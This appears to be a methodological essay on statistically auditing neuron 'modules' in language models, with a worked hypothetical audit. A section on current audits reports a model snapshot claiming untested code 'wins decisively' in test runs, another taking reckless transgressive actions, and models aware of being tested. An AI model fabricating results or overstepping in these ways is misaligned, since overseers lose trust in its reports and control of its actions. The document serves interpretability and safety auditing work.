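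The audit stops at the first result that rules out the claim, and the auditor then reports the strongest claim whose checks the module has passed. Some failures rule out only part of a claim. If a module fails only against the covariance-keeping null, for example, the auditor drops the word "separate" from the claim and continues the audit with the weaker wording.

An auditor may also rename or trim a module after it fails, but has to test the new version on prompts they didn't use to make the change. Someone who tries five different module counts and reports the best result must try the same five on each null run and take the best result there too.

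### Which check exposes which artefact

An artefact that fails one check can easily pass several others, so the number of checks a module passes is a poor guide to its quality.

| Artefact | Check that exposes it | Check it can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Search over noise | The same search on shuffled activations | An ordinary significance test on the discovery prompts |
| Continuous gradient | The covariance-keeping null, and a histogram of the prompts | Resampling and held-out prompts |
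| Untrained structure | The same search on networks with random weights | Shuffled activations |
| Unstable partition | New seeds, starting partitions and samples of prompts | A comparison of block means with any null |
| Confound | Prompts that vary the function and the confound separately | Resampling from the same collection |
| Wrong label | Predictions from the label on new prompts, compared with swapped labels | Every null model |
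| No causal role | Ablation, compared with matched random groups | All the checks above |

### How much proof each claim needs

The pilot and one shuffled matrix are enough for researchers who only want to decide what to investigate next, as long as they treat the module names as guesses.

A monitor needs steps 5 and 6, but not ablation. It also needs an error rate measured on the requests it will actually receive. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a monitor that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will raise more than 100 false alarms for each malicious request it catches.

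An audit should require step 7 before accepting that a module carries out a function, however well the module did on the earlier steps. To accept that the model learned the module in training, it should require step 4.

The hardest claim to support is that a model has no module for something harmful. The auditor has to measure how often the search finds modules that are there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a module for planning cyberattacks, and the search finds none. If the search detects 90 percent of such modules, the chance falls to

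(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 4 percent

If the search detects only 20 percent of modules, the chance is still 26 percent. The detection rate is itself uncertain. A search that recovers 18 of 20 planted modules might have a true detection rate as low as 72 percent, which would leave an 11 percent chance.

Modules planted in the activation matrix also test only the search. A real module may need a particular trigger, and if no prompt in the collection contains it, the matrix has no block to find. A better test is to train some copies of the model to have the harmful function, give auditors a mix of copies with and without it, and measure how often they identify the ones that have it. That detection rate applies only to functions similar to those trained into the copies.

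### What carries over from genomics

Rerunning the whole search on null data works for neurons as it does for genes. Module preservation also works well for neurons, except for its thresholds, which very large modules pass too easily.

Possible confounds are easier to track for prompts than for tissue samples. Researchers can count the tokens in a stored prompt years later, but they may never find out which day an old tissue sample was processed. A prompt's source and template are harder to reconstruct than its token count, so researchers should record them at the start.

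Enrichment tests need the most change, because language models have no equivalent of biologists' curated lists of what genes do. Prompt categories are a partial substitute, but they describe only the inputs. For neurons, an enrichment test is best used to suggest a label, which the auditor then tests with new prompts and interventions.

A method's benchmark results also transfer poorly from one kind of data to another. Saelens and colleagues found that some biclustering methods that did poorly overall, such as ISA and QUBIC, could sometimes compete with the best methods on human or simulated data. An auditor should therefore measure a method's detection rates in the activations of the model under audit.

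Language models also allow some checks that biologists can rarely run. Auditors can test unlimited inputs and ablate neurons easily. They can also repeat a measurement exactly, so if two runs disagree, the cause is the search or the choice of prompts, not measurement error. They can even compare the model with 19 untrained copies of it, which biologists can't do with an organ. All of this requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack.

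### A reporting workflow and its critics

The researchers behind *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* propose a workflow for any claim about how a network works. They treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which should correctly predict the answers to a stated set of questions about it. Applied to modules, their steps are:

1. State the behaviour and inputs to explain, the questions the explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error.
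2. Report how much error remains with the best explanation.
3. Work out whether the evidence supports one explanation or several. If it supports several, report them all.
4. Report how the result varies with seeds, datasets, checkpoints, interventions and choices in the analysis.
5. Compare the result with null models.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, what it assumes, and which alternatives remain.

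Step 2 guards against accepting a module only because it is better than the alternatives. A module could reproduce a layer's effect better than any other and still be a poor account of what the layer does, for example if the KL divergence is 2 when the rest of the layer is off.

The researchers give a very small example for step 3. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so each unit gives the right output every time when the other is switched off. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the explanation that uses only A is as simple as the one that uses only B.

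Switching units on shows which explanation is correct. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that contains only B predicts 0. An explanation that contains only A also fails when the researcher sets B to 1. Only the explanation with both units predicts every case correctly. An auditor can similarly raise a module's activations as well as remove them. The researchers acknowledge, though, that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

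They also reply to five objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Better methods will solve these problems | Many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers added case by case |
| A network really does implement one particular algorithm | Then the evidence still has to single out that algorithm |
| Scientists can choose the simplest explanation | Several explanations are often equally simple |
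| Statistics can describe a network without any causal theory | That works for descriptions, but many claims are about what a part of the network does |
| An explanation only has to be useful | A test of usefulness without a null can also produce false findings |

The last reply is right, but the null should match how the module will be used. If a monitor has to recognise programming requests, the fairest comparison is with a simple rule such as counting brackets.

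*Dead Salmons* points out that several nulls need one run of the network or less, and that none of these methods requires retraining. Co-clustering takes more compute than the methods the paper addresses because every null run needs its own search, but even 63 hours on one machine is a small expense for a company that trains large models.

They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. That seems reasonable, since requiring 99 null runs before anyone looks at a heat map would discourage useful research. But the exemption should end once a paper's conclusions present the modules as functional units of the model. They want every paper to report nulls, uncertainty and scope, but they don't insist on their mathematical notation.

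### Interpretability in current audits

Anthropic already uses evidence from inside its models in its safety assessments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an investigation that used natural language autoencoders. Each autoencoder consists of one language model that turns an activation vector into a written description and another that tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They note that training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

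For Mythos 5.1, an investigator based on Claude used the tool on transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. Claude then clustered the written findings, rather than neurons, into patterns of behaviour, and people reviewed the clusters. In one case, an early snapshot of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had run no tests. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "never actually ran it in the session", which Anthropic interprets as awareness of the fabrication.

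The description was accurate, but the model under study had no tools for running code in that session, and its activations probably carry information about the session. The describing model might have used that information to report that no test took place, whether or not the model under study represented its own statement as false. A good control would be sessions in which the model did run the tests. The card's section on these analyses reports no such control, no null and no false-positive rate.

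Anthropic concludes that none of the patterns indicates a significant misalignment concern. This is close to a claim of absence, so its reliability depends on how often the method finds a serious problem when there is one. In a suitable kind of test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the tool to AI agents that had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than the baselines. The researchers also used independent methods to check their findings about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

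Other system cards contain similar evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes using gradients to pick out the causally important features from a sparse autoencoder. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also checked whether suppressing the model's internal signs of being tested changed its behaviour, which is the type of evidence a causal claim needs.

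The card for Mythos 5.2 reports that, in 43 percent of audit transcripts, a judge model found that descriptions of the activations linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. It would also help to run a null test, in which the auditor gives the judge descriptions taken from other transcripts. If 30 percent of those also passed, the 43 percent would be much less striking.

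Outside evaluators may have less access to a model than its developer does. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model and its visible reasoning. None of this would let an evaluator test a module. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. If that includes the weights, METR could run untrained copies of the model and perform ablations itself.

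None of the evidence described here comes from co-clustered neurons. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", which applies whatever the method.

### An audit of a "mathematics module"

In a hypothetical audit, a search for ten modules in a model with 530,432 neurons returns one with 52,000 neurons and 700 of the 7,000 prompts. Its block mean is 0.74, and its top prompts are all mathematics problems.

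The developer claims that the model uses a separate module for mathematics and that training strengthened this module. The auditor requires p ≤ 0.05 for each part of the claim and sets aside a second collection of prompts.

**Known modules.** The auditor counts a planted module as recovered if its Jaccard index for neurons is at least 0.75. The search recovers 19 of 20 modules with about 50,000 neurons and a block mean of 0.70, but only 11 of 20 with a block mean of 0.36. It recovers none of the 20 modules with 5,000 neurons. The method can evidently find a module like the one in the claim, but the audit can't support claims about small modules.

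The strongest module in any of the 99 shuffled matrices has a block mean of 0.07, compared with 0.74 for the audited module, so p is 0.01. When the null data keep the covariance, 31 of the 99 runs contain a module with a block mean of at least 0.74, so p is (31 + 1)/100 = 0.32. A histogram of the audited module's average activation on each prompt has a single peak. The auditor therefore removes the word "separate" from the claim and continues the audit.

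The null networks are 19 untrained copies of the model, and their strongest modules have block means between 0.39 and 0.47. The trained model's module is clearly stronger than all of these, so the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05, which just passes. Much of the block mean could still come from the prompts and the architecture.

The auditor repeats the clustering on 100 new samples of prompts, and the average Jaccard index for the neurons is 0.71. By Hennig's guidelines, there may be a pattern, but it is doubtful exactly which neurons belong to it. About 31,000 of the 52,000 neurons reappear in at least 95 of the 100 runs, and the auditor keeps only this core. On the second collection, the core neurons have an average correlation of 0.16 with each other, compared with a maximum of 0.04 among 99 random groups from the same layers.

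**Label.** Of the module's 700 prompts, 430 are about mathematics. Shuffling the categories among prompts of similar length, language and format gives 240 on average and never reaches 430 in 999 attempts. Many audits would accept the label at this point. But the auditor notices that the other 270 prompts include recipes, timetables and sports results, and writes 400 new prompts, 100 of each kind:

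| Average activation of the core | With digits | Without digits |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Other topics | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Digits raise the average by 0.7 and mathematics by 0.3. When the auditor adds digits to the matched properties and reshuffles the categories, the expected number of mathematics prompts rises from 240 to 390.

The auditor changes the label to "text with digits" and tests it on 200 fresh prompts, half of which activate the core strongly. A language model that sees only the label and the prompts gets 82 percent right, compared with 64 percent for the label "mathematics" and 51 percent for labels borrowed from other modules.

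For the intervention test, the auditor picks layer 18 and replaces the activations of its 1,240 core neurons with values from other prompts. The auditor compares the result with those for 99 random groups of neurons from the same layer, matched for size and typical activity.

| Average KL divergence | Core off | Random groups, average | Random groups, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with digits | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
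| Other text with digits | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Text without digits | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Switching off the core does more damage than switching off any random group, both on mathematics with digits and on other text with digits (p = 0.01). The extra damage is 0.12 on mathematics and 0.11 on the other text, so the effect is hardly specific to mathematics. Mean ablation gives a similar pattern.

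The model normally answers 91 percent of 500 arithmetic questions correctly. Turning off the core in layer 18 lowers this to 88 percent, but turning off 17 of the 99 random groups lowers accuracy at least as much, which gives a p-value of 0.18. If the auditor keeps the core and removes everything else in the layer, the KL divergence on mathematics is 0.31, not far below the 0.38 from removing the whole layer, so the core is far from sufficient.

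**Verdict.** "About 31,000 of the model's neurons tend to be active together on text with digits, and somewhat more so if the text is mathematical. The module they come from is stronger than any we found in 19 untrained copies of the model. In layer 18, the only layer we tested, the model uses these neurons to predict text with digits. We found no evidence that they form a separate module, or that the model's arithmetic depends on them more than on other neurons in that layer."
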